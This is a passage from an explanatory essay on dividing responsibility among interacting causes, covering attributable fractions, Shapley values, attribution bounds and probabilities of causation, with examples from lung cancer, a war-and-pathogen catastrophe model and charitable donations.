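Separate contributions can also add up to less than the whole. Suppose that a severe international crisis occurs in 2% of periods and always leads to both a war and a pathogen release, either of which would end the world on its own. The total risk is 2%. Preventing only one of the two events would not reduce this risk, because the other would still end the world, so both removal effects are zero. Preventing both events would remove the entire risk, but a funder who assessed peace and biosecurity programmes separately would reject both programmes.

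Epidemiologists call this redundant causation. *Unraveling Causality* uses Rothman's model to explain that one person can be at risk of several sufficient causes at once. In *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) defend using sufficient causes to study redundant causation. Charlie Poole had doubted that it needed any deeper explanation than comparing what happens to a person with and without each exposure.

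The effect is small when the causes are independent and unlikely. Independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Removing the first lowers the total by 8 points and removing the second lowers it by 18, which add up to 2 points less than the total. Those 2 points are the chance that both catastrophes would strike. The crisis produces a much bigger shortfall because it makes the two causes always occur together.

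A cause's removal effect also depends on the length of the period. Rothman and Greenland count a condition as a cause of a disease if, without it, the disease would have occurred later or not at all. If the release in the example would have taken ten years longer than the war to destroy humanity, preventing the war would gain ten years of survival, but the war's removal effect over a century would still be zero. Similarly, the attributable fraction of any cause of death falls to zero over a long enough period, since everyone dies eventually.

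Real data can contain both overlaps, which are cases that removing either factor would prevent, and backups, which are cases that only removing both would prevent. If neither factor ever protects anyone, the sum of the two removal effects exceeds the joint removal effect by the number of overlaps minus the number of backups. For the 451 lung cancers, that difference is 301. Luo and colleagues show that between 67% and 79% of these cancers needed both exposures, while in up to 12% either exposure would have been enough. The four rates can't narrow these ranges further. If 20 of the cancers had a backup, for example, 321 must have needed both exposures.

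Backups are rare in the war-and-pathogen model. Of the 2,060 catastrophes per 100,000 periods, only about 40 occur in wartime but would also have occurred in peacetime. Assuming that war never prevents a release and that neither factor ever prevents a catastrophe, at most that many had a backup. Between 860 and 900 could therefore have been prevented by removing either factor alone.

The two kinds of case can cancel out. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people. One falls ill after either of two exposures, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both ill, so the effects seem to add perfectly. If both people have both exposures, removing either exposure would prevent one of the two illnesses, so the attributable fractions are 50% and 50%. The figures would be the same if each exposure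 had caused one person's illness on its own. A sum of exactly 100% therefore doesn't show that each case had a single cause.

### Whether the shares exist

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, no case has a true division between them, even one that the data can't reveal. His *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974 and reprinted in 2006, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would not show who contributed more. Lewontin thought it made just as little sense to split a person's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

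Biologists often ask instead how much of the variation in a population comes from each source. They usually use analysis of variance, which measures how far individuals differ from the average and divides those differences between factors. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that fowl develop only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only the strain with those genes develops it. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will attribute it to diet.

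Giving everyone the same value of a factor also doesn't necessarily reduce the variance by that factor's part of it. Suppose two breeds of plant both grow to 50 cm in a cool greenhouse, but in a warm one the first still grows to 50 cm while the second grows to 70 cm. With equal numbers of each breed in each greenhouse, the variance in height is 75. Moving every plant to the warm greenhouse eliminates all differences in temperature but raises the variance to 100.

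In Sober's example of a particle under gravity and electricity, a physicist can calculate each force by applying a law to the particle's own situation, without surveying other particles. There is no corresponding law for calculating how much lung cancer smoking produces in someone who has also worked with asbestos, and the rates in other groups show only the effect of removing one exposure or both.

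Knowing the biology in more detail wouldn't necessarily let us work out how much each cause contributed. If a tumour needed one mutation from tobacco smoke and another from asbestos, we could know the entire mechanism and still find only that both were necessary. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne, whom *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* cites with approval, went further and rejected all attempts to assign numerical shares of causality when several factors determine the outcome.

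### Causal strength without shares

The philosopher Robert Northcott agrees with much of Lewontin's criticism but thinks that numbers can still describe the causes of a single outcome. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is an alternative level and W is the background conditions. In Northcott's invented example, a genetically modified plant grows to 85 units with expensive fertiliser. It would have grown to 55 with average fertiliser, and a normal breed would have grown to 80 with the expensive fertiliser. Relative to these alternatives, the fertiliser has a strength of 30 and the breed a strength of 5.

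The result depends on the alternatives, as it should if it is to guide decisions. In Northcott's example, an analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much variation to fertiliser as to breed. But a farmer might have to choose between giving expensive fertiliser to slightly more of the plants, which raises the average height by 3 units, and switching entirely to the modified breed, which raises it by 5. The breed is then the better investment. If the alternatives are no genes and no environment at all, the plant would not exist in either case, so each cause has a strength equal to the plant's full height. Northcott also gives a relative version of the measure, which divides the difference by E(C₁ & W) and has the same form as an attributable fraction. With these alternatives, it gives 100% for genes and 100% for environment.

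Northcott's formula holds the background, W, constant. He acknowledges that changing the cause will also change the background, strictly speaking, but treats this as a technical detail. The change can't be ignored when one cause acts through another. In the war-and-pathogen model, letting releases respond to war adds 3.6 of the 9.3 points in war's total effect, so anyone applying the formula to war would have to leave the release out of W.

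The philosopher Jan Sprenger reached a similar measure from more general principles. In *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2016), Sprenger argued that no single measure could satisfy every natural requirement. In a later version, *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (2017), Sprenger nevertheless favoured the difference that interventions on the cause make to the probability of the effect. This difference is 9.3 percentage points for war and 17 for a release. A ratio would reverse the ranking, because imposing war instead of preventing it makes a catastrophe 47.5 times as likely, compared with 18 times for a release. The difference is more useful for decisions because it gives the number of catastrophes that an intervention would cause or prevent.

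These measures assign numbers to interacting causes of a single event, which Lewontin claimed nobody could do. But these numbers are not shares of the combined effect. War's 9.3 points and the release's 17 add up to 26.3, whereas imposing both raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 50%. Bourrat's *Heritability, causal influence and locality* attributes part of the trouble with the analysis of variance to unstable causal relationships, which change with the background. War's effect in the model is unstable in this sense, because it adds 5 points without a release and 40 with one.

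Some comparisons between causes hold even when the causes interact. Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points of risk, and asbestos alone adds 0.55. Among people exposed to both, removing smoking would lower the risk by 3.84 points, and removing asbestos would lower it by 3.56. Smoking therefore has the larger effect by 0.28 points in both cases, although each effect is much larger when the other exposure is present.

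Of the 451 cancers, 12 would have happened without smoking or asbestos, and between 28 and 138 had only one of the two exposures as a cause. The rest, at least 301, involved both, and neither the rates nor the definitions of causal strength determine how to divide them between smoking and asbestos. Anyone who wants shares that add up to 451 has to choose a rule for those cases.

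## Rules for dividing joint effects into shares

At least 301 of the 451 lung cancers among smokers exposed to asbestos involved both causes, so dividing these cases between smoking and asbestos requires a rule. The best-known rule comes from game theory. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how partners should divide what they earn together. His method adds the partners one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the group's earnings rise when each one joins. Each partner then receives the average of their contributions across all the orders. The same method divides a risk among its causes if we remove the causes one at a time and record how much the risk falls.

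### Removing causes in every order

We can remove smoking and asbestos in two orders.

| Order | Credit to smoking | Credit to asbestos | Cancers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 451 − 67 = 384 | 67 − 12 = 55 | 12 |
| Asbestos first | 95 − 12 = 83 | 451 − 95 = 356 | 12 |
| Average | 233.5 | 205.5 | 12 |

Smoking's Shapley value is 233.5 cancers, or 51.8% of the total, and asbestos's is 205.5, or 45.6%. The other 12 cancers would have happened without either exposure. Whichever cause we remove first gets credit for all 301 cases due to the interaction, so averaging the two orders gives each cause half of them.

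Luo and colleagues get the same figures with a different method. They sort patients by what would have happened to them under each combination of exposures. If only one exposure mattered, they assign it all the responsibility. If both were necessary to cause the cancer, or if either would have been enough, they assign half to each. The four cancer rates don't determine the size of each group, but the unknown sizes cancel out under this rule, so the rates determine the average responsibility exactly.

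Epidemiologists know this method as the average attributable fraction, which Eide and Gefeller introduced in 1995. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define the quantity that goes into the average as

(risk with the causes in S removed − risk with j removed as well) / present risk

where S is the set of causes removed so far and j is the next one to go. This is the sequential attributable fraction of j. It can be useful without any averaging, as *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes, because a health authority may plan to introduce its programmes in a particular order. The average is for people who have no such order in mind. Ten causes have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so Ferguson and colleagues averaged over a random sample of 10,000.

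### Cox's axioms and the choice of weights

The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give four:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Two factors that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
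- If we add two outcomes together, each factor's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

The case of two causes shows why these conditions leave only one answer. The last condition lets us split the 439 preventable cancers into 83 from smoking alone, 55 from asbestos alone and 301 from the interaction. Asbestos makes no difference to the first group, so smoking gets all 83. Smoking makes no difference to the second, so asbestos gets all 55. The two causes play identical roles in the interaction, so each gets 150.5.

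The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made an argument of this kind for risks in general. In *Probability of Causation and the Attributable Proportion Risk* (1984), Cox started with a uranium miner who smokes and develops lung cancer, and proposed a procedure for calculating each factor's share. A year later, in *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications*, Cox used game theory to derive a unique rule from three axioms of "risk accounting". Cox meant the axioms to solve a problem he called "risk externalities", which arises when factors interact.

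The rule's unique answer is only as convincing as its conditions, and the equal split comes entirely from the condition about equal roles. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, compared the game-theory rule with the simpler method of choosing weights and dividing each interaction by them. They found that the two give the same result for relative and attributable risks when the weights are equal. They concluded that the real problem is choosing meaningful weights, and they also discussed weights proportional to the risks of the individual factors. Dividing the 301 cases in proportion to the 83 that smoking causes alone and the 55 that asbestos causes alone raises smoking's share to 59% and lowers asbestos's to 39%.

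Luo and colleagues show that the choice of rule can move the shares even further. One of their rules treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy than smoking and gives asbestos 56–57% of the responsibility. Another gives more weight to age, illness and other background factors and assigns them 37%, although fewer than 3% of the cancers would have happened without either exposure. The first rule also assigns asbestos a fifth of the responsibility for cancers in which it played no part, because the employer had created a hazard. A court might have good reasons to punish the employer for that, but the resulting figure no longer measures what asbestos caused.

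### Holding the other factors fixed or letting them respond

Smoking and asbestos are a simple case because neither affects the other. In the war-and-pathogen model, war makes releases more likely, so the risk without war depends on whether removing war also removes the releases it would have caused. If it does, the probability of a release falls to the peacetime rate of 2%. If it doesn't, that probability stays at 3.6%, and the risk without war is 0.036 × 0.10, or 0.36%.

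| Rule | War's points | Pathogen's points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the release first, then war | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Remove war first, with releases responding | 1.86 | 0.20 |
| Remove war first, with releases held fixed | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| Shapley value, with releases responding | 1.43 (69%) | 0.63 (31%) |
| Shapley value, with releases held fixed | 1.35 (66%) | 0.71 (34%) |

Both Shapley values meet all four conditions. The uniqueness proof takes as given the risk that remains when each set of factors is removed, and the two versions specify that risk differently. They give the same result when we remove the release first, because releases don't affect war in this model.

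Heskes and colleagues study this choice in machine learning, where people use Shapley values to explain how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. They call the version that holds other inputs fixed "marginal" and propose a "causal" version in which the other inputs respond. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal values explain both predictions almost entirely by temperature. Causal values also give credit to the season, which affects the temperature, so they explain the cool autumn day differently from the mild winter one.

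The gap between 66% and 69% is small, but the same choice can decide whether a factor gets any credit. The severe crisis, for example, always leads to both a war and a release, either of which would end the world. If we add the crisis to the list of factors, there are six orders of removal. If war and the release are held fixed, removing the crisis never changes the outcome, so it gets no credit and the other two get half each. If they respond, the crisis gets all the credit in the four orders where it isn't removed last, so its share is two-thirds, and war and the release get a sixth each. War's share then also depends on which factors the modeller lists, since it is a half if the crisis is left out and a sixth if it is included.

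A third version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. The resulting values, which Heskes and colleagues call "asymmetric", give the crisis 100% of the credit. In the original model, they give war 90%. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, also divide the total along a single sequence. This suits a clear chain of events, and some psychologists think people naturally blame the root cause most. But the shares can change sharply when the modeller adds a causal link of zero strength. In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a network outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally gets a credit of a quarter. If the modeller declares that the first input comes before the second but has no effect on it, the first gets zero and the second gets a half.

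Another recent variant, from *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), changes the baseline for Shapley values by comparing each factor with its normal state, which may not be its absence. This is meant to give unusual causes more credit, since people explain a forest fire by the lightning and rarely mention the oxygen. A nuclear arsenal that has existed for decades would therefore get little or no credit for a catastrophe, however much safer the world would be without it.

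Real data show how much the treatment of indirect effects can matter. Ferguson and colleagues twice calculated average attributable fractions for ten stroke risk factors, using an international study in 32 countries. One calculation used a causal graph in which the factors affect each other, and the other included only direct effects.

| Risk factor | With indirect effects | Direct effects only |
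|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Physical inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| **All ten factors** | **88.6%** | **88.6%** |

Inactivity gains three percentage points because exercise also improves blood pressure and body shape, which are also on the list. Alcohol loses a little because its indirect effects partly offset its direct harm. In the fitted model, binge drinking raises the odds of high blood pressure by 65% but lowers the odds of the worst blood-fat readings by 44%. The researchers warn that some of this may be reverse causation, since people often drink less after a doctor diagnoses a heart problem. They present the figures mainly to demonstrate the method.

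### Weitze's five components

In *Causal Attribution Bounds* (2025), the economist Jason Weitze works out which of these rules are defensible and how far apart their answers can be, but doesn't try to find the best one. The analysis covers two causes that each either happen or don't, where the first can affect the second. Their combined effect is the difference between the actual outcome and what the outcome would have been if neither had occurred.

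Let a be 1 if there is a war and 0 if there isn't. Let r(1) and r(0) be 1 if there would be a release with and without a war, respectively, and 0 if there wouldn't. Let y(a, r) be the outcome for each combination of war and release. The interaction, J, is y(1, 1) − y(0, 1) − y(1, 0) + y(0, 0). The combined effect is always the sum of five components.

| Component | Definition | Average in the model | Points |
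|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of war | [y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)] × a | 0.05 × 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Direct effect of a release | [y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)] × r(0) | 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Indirect effect | [y(0, 1) − y(0, 0)] × [r(1) − r(0)] × a | 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Direct interaction | J × r(0) × a | 0.35 × 0.02 × 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Indirect interaction | J × [r(1) − r(0)] × a | 0.35 × 0.08 × 0.20 | 0.56 |
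| **Combined effect** | | | **2.06** |

The four components that involve war are the four parts of VanderWeele's decomposition, each multiplied by the 20% chance of a war. That decomposition divides only the effect of war, so it does not include the release's own direct effect.

Each direct effect clearly belongs to one cause. The other three components need both causes, so each could reasonably be assigned to either. The indirect effect could be assigned to war because war started the chain of events, or to the pathogen because it directly caused the deaths. The interactions could be assigned to either cause because removing either one would eliminate them.

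Weitze therefore counts a rule as causal if it gives each cause its own direct effect and divides the three joint components in any fixed proportions. Three sharing parameters between 0 and 1 describe the division. In the model, war gets

1.00 + 0.16λ₁ + 0.14λ₂ + 0.56λ₃

percentage points and the pathogen gets the rest of the 2.06. The Shapley value with responding releases sets all three parameters to one half. Holding releases fixed changes λ₁ to zero, which gives the whole indirect effect to the pathogen. Removing war first sets all three to 1 if releases respond, and removing the release first sets them all to 0. Anyone who prefers a particular rule can therefore state it as three numbers and explain each one.

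### Four tests for a rule

The same set of rules also follows from four properties.

- **Linearity.** If the outcome doubles, the credits double, and the credits for two outcomes added together are the sums of the separate credits.
- **No Credit for No Effect.** A cause gets nothing if it couldn't have occurred or couldn't have changed the outcome, directly or through the other cause.
- **No Blame for No Harm.** A cause that only ever adds to the outcome, and never weakens the other cause, can't get a negative credit.
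- **Symmetry of Causal Changes.** If war earns a certain credit for triggering a release, it must lose the same credit when it prevents one.

Weitze proves that a rule has all four properties if and only if it is causal in the sense above. In the proof, linearity lets us consider war's own effect, a release's own effect and the interaction separately. If only war can cause a catastrophe, the release's share is zero, so war's share must be the whole effect. If only a release can cause one, war gets a share only where it changed whether a release happened. The properties don't determine the size of that share, so λ₁ remains open. For the interaction, λ₂ remains open for releases that would have happened anyway and λ₃ for those that war triggered. The third property keeps all the parameters between 0 and 1, and the fourth extends the result to wars that prevent releases.

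Last-touch attribution, a common rule in advertising, fails these tests because it gives all the credit for a sale to the last advert the customer saw. In Weitze's example, a customer sees an advert with Colin Kaepernick and then one with Serena Williams. Even if the first advert was the only reason for the purchase, the second gets all the credit, which violates No Credit for No Effect. The rule can also mislead advertisers when both adverts matter. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that display adverts make people respond more strongly to later search adverts, but last-touch attribution would give the display adverts no credit for this effect.

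The last-link rule applies last-touch attribution to catastrophes. It assigns the pathogen 1.16 points, which is 0.10 more than its removal effect and more than any causal rule can assign it. The underlying-cause rule on death certificates fails similarly, because it assigns war 0.04 points more than its removal effect.

### Attribution bounds

Instead of choosing a rule, Weitze recommends reporting the smallest and largest credit that any causal rule could give each cause.

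| | Smallest credit | Largest credit |
|---|---|---|
| War | 1.00 points (49%) | 1.86 points (90%) |
| Pathogen | 0.20 points (10%) | 1.06 points (51%) |

The largest credits in this model are the two removal effects. More data would not narrow these ranges, because we already know every probability in the model exactly. Each rule measures something slightly different, and the range covers all the results. Even so, war gets the larger share unless a rule gives the pathogen more than about 97% of the joint effects.

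The bounds are much less informative for backup causes. In the crisis example, war and the release each have a direct effect of 2 points, and their interaction is −2. With only these two on the list, each one's share could be anything from zero to the full 2 points.

Weitze shows that no standard experiment can determine the bounds without an extra assumption, because some of the necessary averages combine two worlds that can't both occur. It is enough to make the fairly mild assumption that the three joint effects all have the same sign on average. The impossible combinations then drop out, and researchers need to estimate only four risks: the present risk and the risks without the first cause, without the second and without either. The bounds can therefore be easier to estimate than a single share, such as the 66% figure for war, which depends on the risk in a peaceful world that still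 has its wartime releases.

The experiment has to randomise who is eligible for each treatment and let eligible people respond naturally. If the experimenter assigned the second treatment directly, the first could no longer influence it, and there would be no indirect effect to measure.

### One wide range and one narrow one

Weitze's first application is a 2008 experiment by Brader, Valentino and Suhay on how news stories affect attitudes to immigration. Some participants read a story about Latino immigrants and others read one about European immigrants. The researchers then measured anxiety and hostility towards immigrants. Weitze uses the 265 participants with complete records, and treats the story about Latinos as the first cause and anxiety as the second. Effects are in standard deviations of hostility.

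| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The story | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Anxiety | 0.295 | 0.413 |
| Combined effect | 0.451 | 0.451 |

The story's share ranges from 8% to 35%, depending on the rule. The lower bound is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the upper bound is, so a researcher could play down or emphasise the story's influence through the choice of rule. Anxiety accounts for most of the effect under every causal rule. That result depends on a strong assumption, because the researchers randomised the stories but not the anxiety. Anxiety's share also includes the effect of anxiety that people would have felt whichever story they read, and the direct effect of anxiety (0.345) is by far the largest of the five components.

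The second application uses data from a Jamaican programme for toddlers with stunted growth. The original study randomly assigned 129 children to play-based psychological stimulation, a food supplement, both or neither, and researchers interviewed 105 of them again as adults. Weitze estimates that the programme raised the logarithm of earnings by 0.119, with stimulation accounting for between 0.172 and 0.178 and the supplement for between −0.060 and −0.053. The ranges are narrow because the study assigned the two treatments independently, which rules out any indirect effect, and because the estimated interaction was close to zero.

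The effect itself is uncertain despite the narrow range, because none of these estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The percentage shares also don't work as portions of a whole, even though they add up to 100%. Stimulation accounts for about 145–150% of the combined effect and the supplement for about −50% to −45%.

### Single numbers and decisions

Some institutions nevertheless need one number. Price and MacNicoll mention public health management, government compensation programmes and lawsuits. A court that orders two companies to pay for the same injury has to tell each one exactly how much to pay, and it should treat similar companies alike. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* argues that courts don't always follow clear and consistent principles when they do this, and that rules derived from explicit axioms would help. A finance ministry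 that divides a fixed sum between agencies also needs amounts that add up to that sum. Single numbers are also easier to explain than ranges, and many readers given a range would take its midpoint.

These are good reasons to agree on a rule in advance, but they don't make the shares it assigns a measure of what each cause contributed. Weitze accepts that a simple summary can be useful when nobody yet knows what decision it will inform, when people can't carry out the best policy, or when the audience is varied. Even then, he thinks reporting the bounds is more honest than reporting a point within them.

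He is stricter about decisions, and holds that anyone who can fully describe a decision and carry out the best option should calculate that option directly. In the model, cutting the probability of a release by one percentage point lowers the total risk more than cutting the probability of war by one point. If both cost the same, a government should cut the probability of a release, whether war's share is 49% or 90%. But a budget based on either Shapley value would spend about two-thirds of the money on preventing war.

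Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good, have had a similar debate about credit for donations. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes the usual measure, counterfactual impact, as the value of the world with a person or organisation minus its value without them. This is a removal effect for donors. Sempere argues that this measure gives strange results when several people are involved and that Shapley values do better. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, applies Shapley values to donors who have to coordinate, and suggests that an earlier approach by the charity evaluator GiveWell may have been too harsh on the other donor. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* also criticises counterfactual impact, which the philosopher William MacAskill recommended in *Doing Good Better*.

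Suppose a project would save 100 lives and needs $1 million from each of two donors. Either donor could instead save 60 lives alone with the same money. If each expects the other to pay, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 100 lives. Both may then fund the project, although they would have saved 120 lives by giving separately. Each donor's Shapley value for the project is only 50 lives, less than the 60 each could save alone, so using Shapley values would lead both to give separately. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Shapley values* recommends using them to adjust for such double counting.

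Critics reply that the donors only need to think harder about counterfactuals, and two changes to the example support them. In one, the first donor has already paid and can't get the money back. The second donor would then save 100 lives by joining and 60 by giving elsewhere, but comparing a Shapley value of 50 with those 60 lives would wrongly favor giving elsewhere. In the other, neither donor has paid, and the first donor's alternative would save only 10 lives. They should fund the project together, because it would save 100 lives and their separate gifts would save 70. The second donor would reject it, however, after comparing a share of 50 with the 60 lives a separate gift would save.

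Adding up the lives saved under each possible pair of gifts gives the right answer in all three cases, without dividing credit. The donors may still want Shapley values once the project is finished, so that they don't claim 200 lives between them in their annual reports.

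## Assigning responsibility after a catastrophe

Removal effects and shares describe a risk before anyone knows how things will turn out. After a catastrophe, people want to know what caused that particular event and who should answer for it. (Extinction would leave nobody to ask, but a permanent collapse might leave survivors, and smaller disasters raise the same questions.)

In the war-and-pathogen model, a war has a probability of 20% and a release has a probability of 3.6% before the outcome is known. Someone who learns only that a catastrophe happened can update these probabilities by dividing the risk from each combination by the total risk of 2.06%.

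| What happened | Risk in percentage points | Probability given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| War and release | 1.00 | 49% |
| War only | 0.90 | 44% |
| Release only | 0.16 | 8% |

There is therefore a 92% chance that a war occurred and a 56% chance that a release occurred. But a factor can be present without being a cause, since a virus that ended the world during a war might have ended it in peacetime too.

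### Necessary and sufficient causes

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) distinguish two ways one event can cause another. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened.

An action can be necessary for a harm without being close to sufficient for it. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, imagine someone who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a stranger a kilometre away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, since the stranger would otherwise have been fine. It was nowhere near sufficient, because a bullet fired like that nearly always misses everyone,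 but a court would still convict the shooter.

Let p₁ be the probability of the outcome when the cause is present and p₀ the probability when it is absent. If nothing confounds the two events and the cause never prevents the outcome, then

probability of necessity = 1 − p₀ / p₁

probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

For war, p₁ is 0.095 and p₀ is 0.002, so the probability of necessity is 98% and the probability of sufficiency is 9%. If a catastrophe happened in wartime, it almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the war, although most wars don't end in catastrophe.

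A release needs a different calculation, because war confounds its relationship with catastrophe. Comparing periods with and without a release gives a probability of necessity of 97%, but more of the periods with a release were also at war. Tian and Pearl's corrected formula uses the risk that would remain if someone prevented releases:

(2.06 − 1.00) / 1.16 = 0.91

The numerator is the removal effect of a release, and the denominator is the risk from catastrophes that involve a release. The corresponding probability of sufficiency is 17%. If a cause sometimes prevents the outcome, all these figures are minimums.

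Investigators might also establish that both a war and a release took place. Without the release, the probability of catastrophe would have been 0.05 instead of 0.50, so the release was necessary with probability 90%. Without the war, there is a 20% chance that the release would have happened anyway and, if it had, a 20% chance that it would still have been fatal. The war was therefore necessary with probability 96%, assuming that war never prevents a release and that periods prone to peacetime releases are no more fragile than others. The two probabilities add up to 186%, so they can't serve as shares of responsibility.

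### When the but-for test fails

Lawyers call an event a "but-for" cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This test works for most cases, but it can miss obvious causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but her throw fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

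Suppose a nuclear war starts a famine that would kill everyone, but a virus that would have been released with or without the war kills them first. If the virus had not been released, the famine would have ended humanity. The virus would have done so even without the war. Neither the war nor the release therefore passes the but-for test, although the virus killed everyone.

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to run the but-for test while holding certain other facts fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, those facts must keep the values they actually had. The famine did not kill the last survivors. If we hold that fixed and remove the release, humanity survives, so the release was an actual cause. Removing the war would not prevent extinction, because the virus still kills everyone whatever else we hold fixed, so the war was not a cause. It would have been one if it had led to the release, because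 removing it would then remove both threats.

In overdetermination, two causes act together although either would have been enough. If the famine and the virus both reach the last survivors at once, each is a cause under earlier versions of the definition. Under the 2015 version, only the pair is a cause, and each event is part of it. Halpern shows that this result can change if the modeller adds variables that record how the outcome came about. With a separate variable for "killed by both", each event becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern argues that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful, and he doesn't claim to have found the one correct definition.

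All these definitions give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before a given supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

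| Sequence | War | Release |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe needed both | 1 | 1 |
| Either was enough, and both acted at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The virus killed everyone before the war's famine could | 0 | 1 or 1/2 |

The last entry depends on whether we allow a scenario with a war and no virus in which the famine somehow kills nobody. If that is too far-fetched, we also have to remove the war, which counts as one change and halves the release's responsibility.

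Degrees of responsibility don't add up to 1, and dividing compensation by them requires another rule. In the severe crisis that always leads to both a war and a release, either of which is fatal, the war and the release each have a degree of 1/2 and the crisis has a degree of 1. Still, these degrees are better than the removal effects of the war and the release, which are both zero. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

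Responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In our model, a government that starts a war has a degree of blame of just over 9% for any resulting catastrophe, even though the war will almost certainly turn out to have been necessary for the catastrophe if one follows. A prosecutor could object that the government should have known about some extra danger, such as a poorly guarded laboratory, and calculate the blame as if it had known.

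### Dividing responsibility for one illness

A worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and now has lung cancer may seek compensation from an employer, for which a court might need a percentage. Luo and colleagues calculate one by sorting patients into "latent causal types", according to whether they would have developed cancer under each combination of exposures. There are sixteen possible types, but only eight are compatible with a worker who had both exposures and got the disease. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, five are left: the cancer needed both exposures, needed only smoking, needed only asbestos, would have resulted from either one alone, or would have happened anyway.

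Nobody can observe the worker's type, so the method averages over the types, weighting each by its probability. The top row below shows the result of splitting responsibility equally whenever both exposures matter.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Balanced, with more weight on background | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2.39% |
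| Workplace-oriented | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2.39% |

The unknown frequencies of the types cancel out only when a factor's total responsibility in the two types where the exposures interact equals its total in the two types where only one exposure matters. The two oriented rules do not meet this condition, so they give ranges.

The data can also make one cause's share the largest whichever rule is used. When Luo and colleagues raised the cancer rate for asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4%, asbestos received the largest share under all four rules. With the real rates, smoking receives a larger share than asbestos under three rules and a smaller one under the fourth, so a court's answer would depend on its view of the employer's conduct.

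Let r₁₁ be the cancer rate with both exposures, r₁₀ the rate with smoking alone, r₀₁ the rate with asbestos alone and r₀₀ the rate with neither. Smoking's share under the equal split is

(r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁

This is smoking's Shapley value divided by the worker's risk.

The method assumes that nothing confounds the exposures with the disease. It also leaves out indirect effects, so it doesn't suit a war that can trigger a release. If we apply the formula anyway to a catastrophe that involved both, the war gets 45% of the responsibility and the release gets 55%. But four in five wartime releases would not have happened without the war. If removing the war also removes those releases, the Shapley shares become 53% for the war and 47% for the release.

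### Heatwaves and the companies behind the emissions

Climate scientists already assign causes to individual disasters. They estimate the probability of an event such as a heatwave in the present climate, p₁, and in a simulated climate without human emissions, p₀. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁. Hannart and colleagues point out that this equals the probability of necessity if emissions never prevent the event. Confounding isn't a concern because the modeller sets the emissions.

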